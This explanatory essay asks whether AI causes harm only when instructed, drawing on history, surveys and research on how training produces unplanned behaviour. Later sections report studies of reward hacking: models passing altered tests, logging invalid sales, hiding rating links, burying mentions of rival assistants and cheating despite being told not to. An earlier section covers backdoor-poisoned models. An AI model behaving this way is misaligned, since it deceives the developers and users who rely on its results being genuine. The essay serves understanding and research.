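# AI harm that no one intended, and the claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do

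## What the claim says and who holds it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed human judgement, such as answering questions in plain language, choosing the next video to show someone or steering a car. Many people believe that an AI system does only what people instruct it to do, and conclude that it can harm someone only if a person tells it to. Versions of this belief, here called the programmed-behaviour view, are older than the electronic computer, and informed people still defend them.

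Part of the view is plainly true. People use AI to deceive, defraud and attack others on purpose, and in those cases the system does what its user wants. The dispute is over whether AI also causes harm that nobody asked for.

### Harm, instruction and intent

A person suffers harm when something leaves them worse off in body, mind, property or reputation. An instruction is anything a person uses to tell a system what to do, including a line of code, a typed request or a target such as "sell more". A person intends a result when they act to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

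Intending a harm differs from knowing that it will happen. A farmer might set a machine to spray insecticide on a field beside a neighbour's beehives. If she does it to kill the bees, she intends their deaths. If she does it to save her crop, knowing that the wind will carry the spray to the hives, she foresees the deaths without wanting them. If the hives never cross her mind, she overlooks the harm. Some overlooked harms are easier to foresee than others. A glance over the fence might have shown her the hives, or the neighbour might have put them behind a hedge that morning.

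In every case, the machine is set to spray this field and the bees die, so nobody can tell from the setting alone what the farmer wanted. A harmful instruction here means one whose giver wants the harm. Someone might stretch the term to cover the farmer who knew about the wind, but it cannot sensibly cover the one who never thought of the hives.

### Lovelace and Turing

The British mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the view its classic wording in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. To prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, takes this passage as the last word on the subject.

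Lovelace was writing about originality, not danger. She also pointed out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out beforehand, provided somebody knows the series of operations. Even on her account, a machine can produce a result that no person had in mind.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered Ada Lovelace in 1950. He first replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated what they would do. He thought people who consider this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. In his second reply, he imagined a machine that learns from rewards and punishments, and expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He found it strange to insist that such a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He also answered the objection that a machine's rules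 are fixed and so cannot change with learning. The rules that govern how the machine learns stay fixed, he explained, while the rules that learning alters hold only for a time.

Halpern, a former IBM programmer, complains that Turing made too much of the missing "only" in Lovelace's sentence, since she obviously meant it. That seems right about Lovelace, but it does not affect the argument from learning, which Turing directed at the version that includes "only".

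### Wiener and Samuel

Within a decade, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that, he reported, learned in eight or ten hours of machine time to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a rough list of features of a position that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or whether some of them were good or bad, so the program worked that out by playing.

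Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, thought learning machines disproved the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener (1960) described this belief in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, and wrote that people inferred from it that they could always step in and correct the machine. He rejected both the belief and the inference. Learning machines find strategies their makers did not foresee, and they work so fast that people may not understand what a machine is doing, or know that they should stop it, until it has finished.

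Wiener's examples involve no malicious orders. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it makes six months' worth of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. A military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, and it wins on points but the country does not survive. Wiener advised checking beforehand that the purpose given to the machine is the one people actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Both examples were hypothetical, and the checkers program, which was real, hurt nobody. Wiener argued in 1960 that such harm was possible, but he had no recorded case of it.

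Samuel answered in *Science* that September. He wrote, in passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own intentions, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. Anyone who disagrees, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

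Samuel's own program makes this harder to accept, since he had put in a method for finding the weights, not the weights themselves. He could fairly reply that the weights followed from the method, as the answer to a long division follows from its steps. But then "put in" means only that the output follows from the input, not that anybody wanted the output or knew of it. The bottle factory's behaviour was "put in" in this sense, and it still bankrupted the owner. Wiener and Samuel could both have been right, because Wiener was asking whether people would get what they wanted and Samuel was asking where the machine's behaviour came from.

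The exception for malfunctions does not account for every error either. Turing had already distinguished a machine that breaks down from one that works exactly as built and reaches a false conclusion.

In a report for *Fortune*, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) recorded more of Samuel's reasoning. Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, and even their ways of modifying them, but insisted that no machine would do this until someone had shown it how to proceed. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. Burck linked the idea to devices such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose connections grew stronger automatically after successful responses. Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's chatbots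 are not copies of the brain, so they are not the exception he had in mind, but like the Perceptron, they have connections that training adjusts automatically.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified and Wiener's later preoccupation with them almost paranoid. The same comments quote a calmer passage from 1952, in which Wiener described the danger in machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Even this milder warning allows for unintended harm, because people do not intend their own stupidities.

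### Recent defenders

James Lewis makes the strongest recent case for the claim in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis, where he is a fellow. "Machines don't have intent," he writes. "They have instructions." He takes intent to mean a machine deciding independently to serve its own interests, which he says has never happened. In his view, a program may use probability to choose a course of action, and may even write the code to carry it out, but it still pursues objectives that people gave it. He attributes failures to coding errors or a lack of rules about how to write the code.

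Lewis's practical worry is that when a company says its AI "went rogue", it moves liability from the people who built the system to the system itself. He would prefer safety standards for programming AI tools, so that people could measure error and assign liability.

Lewis's argument effectively rebuts a bad excuse, but it does not show that AI causes harm only when instructed to, and he does not claim that it does. His own examples include self-driving cars that run over pedestrians, and he accepts that poorly written or badly thought-out instructions cause errors. His claim that every mistake comes from faulty code or a missing rule is weaker, because it assumes a programmer could find the faulty line or write the missing rule.

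Halpern holds that robots do exactly what we have told them to do, but he concedes that this is not necessarily what we want. If a robot kills someone, he argues, its program caused the death whether or not the programmer intended it, and the programmer may be horrified. He places responsibility on the programmer, or on the commander who sent a machine without common sense into a situation that required it, and never on the robot. Halpern also describes software that learns to pick out pictures of cats by some feature that nobody knows, perhaps a single dot in the corner of every training picture. He expects researchers to find the feature eventually, at which point the program will look like ordinary software. They may well find it, but discovering afterwards how a program works is different from having written it to work that way.

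Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show*, from the end of 2023, compares AI to a puppet whose only goals are the ones people give it, and warns that talk of autonomy helps AI's makers shirk responsibility. But it acknowledges that developers cannot always connect what they intended with how the AI behaves.

### Three readings of the claim

Lewis and Halpern would reject the sentence "AI harms people only when someone instructs it to", although many readers will think they are defending it. The view that AI does only what it is programmed to do combines at least three claims, and different evidence is relevant to each.

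On the causal reading, no AI harm occurs without a harmful instruction. To refute this, a critic needs one clear case in which an AI system caused injury or loss even though no one who developed, ran or used it had asked for harm. An investigator has to check all of these people, because a case with even one malicious user would be consistent with the claim. A defender could also keep the claim by counting every instruction that led to harm as a harmful one, but that would imply that Wiener's factory owner ordered his own bankruptcy.

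On the authorship reading, the claim means that a person wrote into the system everything it does. Surprise does not refute this. A pocket calculator prints square roots that its designers never saw, but they still wrote every step. Behaviour that comes from no step anyone wrote would refute it. The obvious place to look is among trained models, whose behaviour comes from numbers that software adjusts automatically on data, not from rules that people write line by line. A defender may answer that people chose the data and the method of adjustment, and so "programmed" the result in a wider sense. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two AI pioneers whom Burck interviewed for the other side, argued that genes and experiences program people too. If they were right, being "programmed" in this wider sense does not distinguish a machine from its programmer.

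On the responsibility reading, people, and never the machine, must answer for what a machine does. Incident reports alone cannot settle this, since it is partly a claim about what ought to happen. It would be hard to defend if no person could fairly be held to answer for certain harms, or if a machine could itself deserve blame. Whether a machine could deserve blame depends on one's theory of machine intention.

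An invented case shows how the readings differ. A clinic buys software that sorts patients' messages so that nurses see the urgent ones first. The supplier trains it on five years of old messages, using the speed of the nurses' replies as a sign of urgency. Patients who wrote in broken English had usually waited longer because the nurses had to find an interpreter, so the trained model ranks such messages low. A man writes in broken English that his chest hurts. A nurse opens the message six hours later, and he is left with permanent heart damage.

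Nobody wanted or asked for that, so the causal reading is false in this case. The authorship reading is also false, because nobody wrote a rule about broken English, and the supplier's engineers would have been appalled to find one. The case does not refute the responsibility reading. The supplier used reply times without asking why some replies were slow, and the clinic stopped having a nurse skim the whole inbox, so the man has questions for both of them rather than for the software.

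### How common the belief is

There is little evidence on how many people hold the programmed-behaviour view. The most direct figure comes from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). In that survey, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed and the rest took neither side.

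That question does not mention harm, and answers elsewhere in the survey suggest that far fewer people accept the causal reading. Just 14.9% thought that AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way, while 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 11.1% disagreed. That 69.5% and the share who agreed that AI does only what people tell it add up to 111% of the sample, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a tenth of respondents hold both beliefs, which are compatible, as Wiener's factory shows.

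The responsibility reading has less support among the public than among the essayists. Eom and colleagues found that 65.3% of respondents wanted generative AI systems held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, though they could give that answer and still blame the company.

A second survey bears on the authorship reading. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran it among 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and Mishra (2026) reanalysed the data in *How do people think AI works?* A third of respondents thought that AI learned to write because programmers wrote down rules for writing, while 39% correctly said that it had read huge amounts of text. Asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% knew that it guesses which words should come next, and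 regular users did no better, at 27%. The database and script answers both imply that a person wrote the words before the chatbot produced them.

Research in schools and universities adds little evidence about how many people hold the claim. Bewersdorff, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Myths, mis- and preconceptions of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 25 studies selected from 591 records. Learners in those studies often knew little about how AI works and tended to credit it with human traits, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it does only what it is programmed to do. Both mistakes appear in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study of written answers in which some children described AI in human terms and others described machines with knowledge already installed.

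## How training produces behaviour that no one wrote

The authorship reading, that a person wrote into a system everything it does, is true of much software. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) gives the example of a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Its designer determines every step when writing the code, so anyone who wonders why it printed 89 can find the lines responsible.

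Suppose a fruit packer wants a camera to pick out bruised apples. She could write a rule that rejects an apple if more than 5% of its surface is darker than a certain shade. The rule will sometimes reject a good apple with a shadow on it, but she can trace the mistake to the 5% threshold and raise it to 8%.

She could also train a model to do the job. In that case engineers write or choose four things:

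- the architecture, which is the arithmetic that turns a photograph into a score, with blanks for adjustable numbers called weights
- the objective, usually a formula called the loss that measures how wrong the scores are
- the training procedure, which changes the weights to reduce the loss
- the data, here photographs of apples that someone has labelled as bruised or sound.

The training procedure finds the weights, often starting from random values, and the programmers do not write them. The weights then determine which apples the system rejects.

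### One step of training

The usual procedure is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss for a given weight is a slope, which tells how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If the slope is positive, a larger weight means larger errors, so the weight should come down. If it is negative, the weight should go up. The update rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss

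The learning rate is a number that engineers pick to control the size of each step.

Suppose the packer trains her classifier on photographs of four bruised apples and four sound ones. A real classifier works from thousands of pixel values, but to keep the sums short, suppose the photographs differ in only two ways. Three of the bruised apples show a dark patch, and so does one sound apple, where the patch is only a shadow. The background is blue behind all the bruised apples, because the packer keeps her rejects on a blue tray, and white behind the sound ones. She has never told the engineers about the tray and has probably never thought about it.

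The classifier's score is the patch weight if there is a patch, plus the background weight if the background is blue. The score should be 1 for a bruised apple and 0 for a sound one, and the loss is the average of the squared errors. Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

At the start every apple scores 0, so each bruised apple scores 1 too low, an error of −1, and each sound apple has no error. With eight photographs and this loss, the gradient for a weight is a quarter of the summed errors on the photographs that have the feature. Three bruised apples have a patch, which gives −0.75. All four have a blue background, which gives −1. The first step is therefore:

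patch weight = 0 − 0.5 × (−0.75) = 0.375

background weight = 0 − 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5

The background weight, which responds to the tray, is already larger than the patch weight. In the second step the errors on the patch cancel out, so its weight stays at 0.375, while the background weight rises to about 0.61. After that the patch weight falls, because the patch leads to a wrong score on the shadowed apple and the background never does. By the twentieth step the weights are about 0.03 for the patch and 0.97 for the background. If a score above 0.5 counts as bruised, the classifier now gets all eight photographs right. The packer then installs it over a white conveyor belt, where an apple with an obvious bruise scores 0.03 and goes to the shop.

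Nobody wrote a rule about blue trays. If the packer had photographed every apple once on the tray and once off it, the same code would have produced weights of about 0.67 for the patch and 0.17 for the background, and the classifier would have caught that apple.

Engineers train large models, which have far more weights, with the same rule, usually with refinements. They normally estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

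### Training a language model

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words). At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

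A model needs some geography to predict the next word of "The capital of France is" and some grammar to predict the next word of a French sentence. Training builds both into the model's weights because they reduce prediction error, though no engineer enters a list of capitals or a rule about adjectives. In a 2025 post introducing two papers on how models like Claude work inside, Anthropic researcher Adam Jermyn wrote that these models "aren't programmed directly by humans". They learn their own strategies for solving problems during training.

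A pretrained model continues a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers tune it. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same next-token loss to examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring process gives each a number called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from an automatic test, a second model that judges style, or users' ratings. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that most such scores are proxies for what developers care about.

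A model can sometimes exploit a flawed score without doing the task, but unplanned behaviour can also arise in a model that does the task. The reward often covers a whole response, so training can strengthen any feature that tends to accompany a high score, including features the reward's designers never considered.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

A well-documented medical case from before chatbots resembles the blue tray. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers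 attributed the difference to sicker patients at Mount Sinai and a looser standard for labelling an image positive.

The researchers' network had 6,963,081 weights, which they adjusted by stochastic gradient descent with an initial learning rate of 0.01. They measured its performance as the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

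A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two sources were tested separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. Mixing the images made the task easier, which makes sense if the network could tell where an X-ray came from. Ranking the mixed images by hospital alone scores 0.861.

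The X-rays contained many clues to their origin. The researchers trained a second network to name the source of each image, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Even without the token, most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify its source.

That showed only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital as a clue. To find out whether networks do use it, Zech and colleagues built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources changed. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on familiar sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the score on familiar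 sources rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The researchers wanted a pneumonia detector each time and changed only the mix of patients, but the resulting networks behaved differently. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI does only what it is programmed to do.

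The study used old images, so it harmed no patients, but it describes how a similar shortcut could. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network might learn to detect tubes instead of the collapse, and in an emergency department it could then miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not had a tube inserted yet.

The shortcuts that models learn in training still surprise researchers. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to calculate what a small network would do, given the network's weights and its input. Accuracy stopped improving at 45%. The small network adds its input to the result of its main calculation, so a guess based on the input alone is right 45.1% of the time. The language model had learned to make that guess and was ignoring the weights.

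### A reward that produced goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odder habit in widely used chatbots. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. Use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4. By then OpenAI could see that they were concentrated in conversations where the user had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else.

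The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, and during reinforcement learning OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage it. Investigators compared responses to the same task that did and did not contain the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the responses that contained them. OpenAI says it rewarded these words unknowingly.

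The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but over the course of training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them, so OpenAI's request for whimsy doesn't fully explain the increase. OpenAI attributes it to the habit carrying over from one setting to the other. Developers also reuse a model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning, so mentions of goblins in one round of training can lead to more in the next. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and although that model never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

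OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it also added a written instruction to suppress mentions of goblins and other creatures. Willison (2026) reproduced the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless clearly relevant.

The evidence here is weaker than in the pneumonia study. OpenAI was investigating its own product, and it does not report training the same model again without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Still, the clustering, the scores and the parallel rise fit its explanation, and the company had little to gain from inventing it. Because goblins are harmless, the case helps test the authorship reading but not the causal one. Training would strengthen a harmful habit in the same way if that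 habit happened to accompany high scores.

### Whether training is just another way of programming

Someone who accepts all this can still describe training as programming in the wider sense, since engineers chose the set-up and the computer carried out their code exactly. In principle, running it again with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order would produce the same model. The outcome was therefore settled when the engineers started training, much as Samuel's reasoning would suggest.

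The objection is right that people play a large part in what AI does. Johnson and Verdicchio complain of a "sociotechnical blindness" that hides the human role at every stage of designing and deploying AI. For example, somebody photographed the rejects on a blue tray, and somebody at OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward. But Johnson and Verdicchio also describe AI research as designing artefacts that can reach a goal "without having their course of action fully specified by a human programmer".

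One of their examples helps show where the objection goes wrong. A program buys shares in the best available company, using criteria its designers coded. They cannot predict what it will buy until they see the market data, but anyone could then work it out by applying the criteria. The data determines only which company best meets the criteria the designers chose. When engineers train a model, the data also helps determine the criteria themselves. The packer's engineers set a low loss on eight photographs as the goal, and training produced the preference for white backgrounds.

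The packer put the tray in the training data, but she also put in the time of day, the angle of the light and the grain of the table. The model could have used any of these as its criterion if it had happened to match the labels. A defender who counts the data as programming would seem to have to work backwards from the finished weights to say that she programmed the model to use the tray and not one of the others.

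The stronger part of the objection is that engineers can often predict the general direction of a model's behaviour. OpenAI could expect a reward for playfulness to make its model more playful. Zech and colleagues correctly suspected that an uneven split of patients would make their networks do well on familiar hospitals and badly elsewhere. But they were testing a shortcut they already had in mind, and they missed others. They found that a network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards with 100% accuracy, and they noticed why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so even a detector built for that one hospital could have picked up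 a shortcut that its makers did not know about.

Choosing a procedure is therefore different from specifying its outcome, even if the procedure completely determines the outcome. The people who choose it may still be responsible for a good deal, because they decide which data to use and whether to test the model at an unfamiliar hospital before anyone relies on it. The objection supports the responsibility reading more than the authorship reading it is meant to defend.

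### Reading a model's behaviour from its weights

If engineers could read a trained model as they read code, they would at least know what it would do before they released it. The field that attempts this is called interpretability, and Halpern was in effect relying on its success with his cat pictures.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell from the 17,253 weights of a small network, without running it, that the network played the video game Breakout. That same month, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, and both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

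The feat is less impressive than it sounds, because a person can do something similar. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used a few lines of code to turn the first layer of weights into a heatmap that visibly shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three less familiar games, Astra could usually describe the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. Its description of a Whac-A-Mole network included all nine holes but wrongly had the player collecting moles by stepping on them.

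Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude did the local arithmetic accurately but interpreted the networks using datasets it already knew. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs.

A more practical test is whether a reader can find something wrong with a model before anyone uses it. Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models, one clean and one poisoned so that a keyword would make it write gibberish. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the researchers added the poison throughout training. When they added it only at the end, Astra was right 7 times out of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or worked out what the poisoned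 model would do. A warning that something is wrong is useful, but an engineer also needs to know what the fault does to judge whether it will hurt someone.

The same researchers also had Astra write a network by choosing its weights directly, without training. Its Breakout player used 815 of the 20,486 available weights, and two AI models independently translated it into ordinary code that made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. In contrast, a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning had almost no weights set to zero, and the researchers say it is almost impossible to work out exactly what each part of a trained network does. A neural network can therefore be readable if its author planned it as a program, but training does not start from such a plan.

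Astra's skill with weights may itself have been unplanned. Outside researchers reported it before OpenAI did. Goworek and colleagues suspect it was a side effect of training on coding tasks, though they cannot rule out that OpenAI trained the model on similar problems.

All these networks are tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, and two leading teams now have less ambitious goals for understanding the big models. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediately useful problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding its models' mechanisms and now gives more attention to catching unwanted behaviour and finding its causes. These are decisions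 about priorities, and full understanding may still come.

For now, engineers learn most of what they know about a large model's habits by watching what it does. Zech's team exposed the hospital shortcut by testing networks on different mixtures of patients. OpenAI first checked for the goblins because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher had noticed a few. It then found their source by comparing responses and reward scores.

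## Systems that score well without doing the task

ChatGPT's goblins appeared in answers that otherwise did what users wanted. Training can also produce a system that scores well without doing the task. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

### A boat that went in circles

A system's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each situation. The policy's true value, V, is how well it does what the designers want, on average. Designers can rarely compute V, so they train the system on a proxy, R, that they can measure. Specification gaming is a change in policy that raises R without raising V.

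Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use a more practical test: an action games the specification if it scores highly under the evaluation function but the developers or users did not intend it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Neither definition depends on what the system wanted or understood, so when researchers call this behaviour "cheating", as they often do, they do not necessarily mean that the system set out to deceive anyone.

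The best-known early case, which Rogero recounts from a collection that DeepMind researchers published in 2020, comes from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted a boat that raced well (V) but trained it on points (R), and it sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of completing the race. In another case from the collection, the proxy was a human observer's opinion. A digital claw that had to grab a ball fooled the observer by hovering in front of the ball.

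*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions an older case, a 1998 program that evolved ways of landing a simulated aircraft. It used a force that would have been alarming in a real landing, but the number was so large that it overflowed in the simulator and came out as zero, and the program received a perfect score.

The boat is a real version of Wiener's imaginary war machine, though it lost only a game.

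Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control, and people now usually put it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens because R is V plus an error. While nobody is trying to raise R, the error may be small enough for R to be a fair guide to V. But training raises R by any available means, and if the error is easier to increase than V, most of the increase in R will come from the error. Engagement, the usual proxy in recommender systems, has the same weakness.

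### Why training moves towards a shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes a set of automatic tests, and 0 if it fails. If the model tries to repair the fault, the program passes 40% of the time, and only when the fault has really been repaired. The model can also use a shortcut that makes the program pass 90% of the time without repairing anything. The developer has never mentioned the shortcut and may not know it exists.

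Let p be the probability that the model takes the shortcut. The average reward and the true value are then:

R = 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p

V = 0.4(1 − p)

As p rises, R goes up and V goes down. What remains is to show that training makes p rise.

Suppose a single weight, w, controls the choice through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^−w), which turns any number into a probability. The slope of that function is p(1 − p). The slope of the average reward as w increases, called the policy gradient, is therefore:

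policy gradient = p(1 − p) × (0.9 − 0.4)

Training adds the learning rate times this amount to w, instead of subtracting it, because the aim is now to raise a reward. The difference in reward is positive, and so is p(1 − p) whenever the model takes the shortcut only some of the time. Every step therefore makes the shortcut more likely, and no term in the formula represents what the developer wanted.

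If the model starts by taking the shortcut in 5% of attempts and the learning rate is 1, the first step adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.024, to the weight. That raises p only to 5.1%, but the steps get larger as p approaches a half:

| Training steps | Attempts that take the shortcut | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that repair the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 42.5% | 38% |
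| about 50 | 50% | 65% | 20% |
| about 100 | 95% | 87.5% | 2% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would think that training was going very well.

The factor p(1 − p) also means that a model cannot learn a shortcut it never takes, since the gradient is zero when p is zero. If the shortcut is rare, the model may train for a long time before it happens to take it and is rewarded.

The developer can reverse the process by fixing the tests. If the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, the difference in reward becomes −0.3, and by the same formula p falls from 95% to 5% in about 165 steps. The developer could also add a checker that gives a reward of 0 to every shortcut it catches. Honest work then earns a higher average reward only if the checker catches more than five shortcuts in nine, because at that rate the shortcut's average reward is 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.4, the same as for honest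 work.

### Models before and after reinforcement learning

The example predicts that reinforcement learning will make gaming more common wherever a shortcut pays. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came close to testing this on real models. They built eight settings, most of them resembling office work or coding:

- A customer service bot has to send every customer a link for rating it, and can protect its rating by leaving the link out when the customer is angry.
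- A sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale.
- A data-entry agent finds that the description of one task is missing and can either report this or make up an answer.
- An email assistant can tell its user to ignore a colleague's message recommending a better email assistant.
- In two coding settings, one easy and one hard, one of the tests expects a wrong answer.
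- In two multiple-choice settings, the question reveals that a wrong or undesirable answer will score highly.

In two of these settings, the researchers subtracted a baseline. They measured how much more often the bot left out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, and how much more often the assistant buried the message about a new email assistant than one about a new Slack assistant. A model that made these mistakes regardless of the customer's mood or the message's subject would score about zero on both measures.

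All the leading models tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of training by comparing four pairs of models with publicly available weights. The second model in each pair was a version of the first with further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits these models' heavy training on coding and mathematics.

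Part of the increase probably reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in the harder settings to game anything. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had learned particular shortcuts in training or picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them. The results are consistent with the two-action example, but they do not show that its mechanism explains the whole increase.

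### Asking a model not to cheat

Telling a model not to cheat may not stop it. The independent evaluator METR tested this on a single task and published the results in June 2025. According to Rogero, models gamed the task in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked them not to cheat, and 70% when it asked them not to reward hack. It was also 70% when the prompt explained that researchers would use the work to fight Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts. The rate was highest, at 95%, when the prompt asked them to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

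The last request may not have backfired. All five rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 runs per prompt, and a 15-point gap between samples that small can easily be chance. But even the lowest rate is far too high for the requests to have worked.

Other experiments found larger effects. For ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues took existing coding tasks, altered the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do, and told models to follow the description. A program that follows the description must fail the altered tests, so any pass counts as cheating. They made two versions of each of 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 programming-contest problems. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

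In the main experiments, models had instructions to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code to pass it. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the software tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%.

The strict prompt greatly reduced cheating on the contest problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software tasks, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating there much more by letting models end the task and call for a human, which lowered the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. This option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

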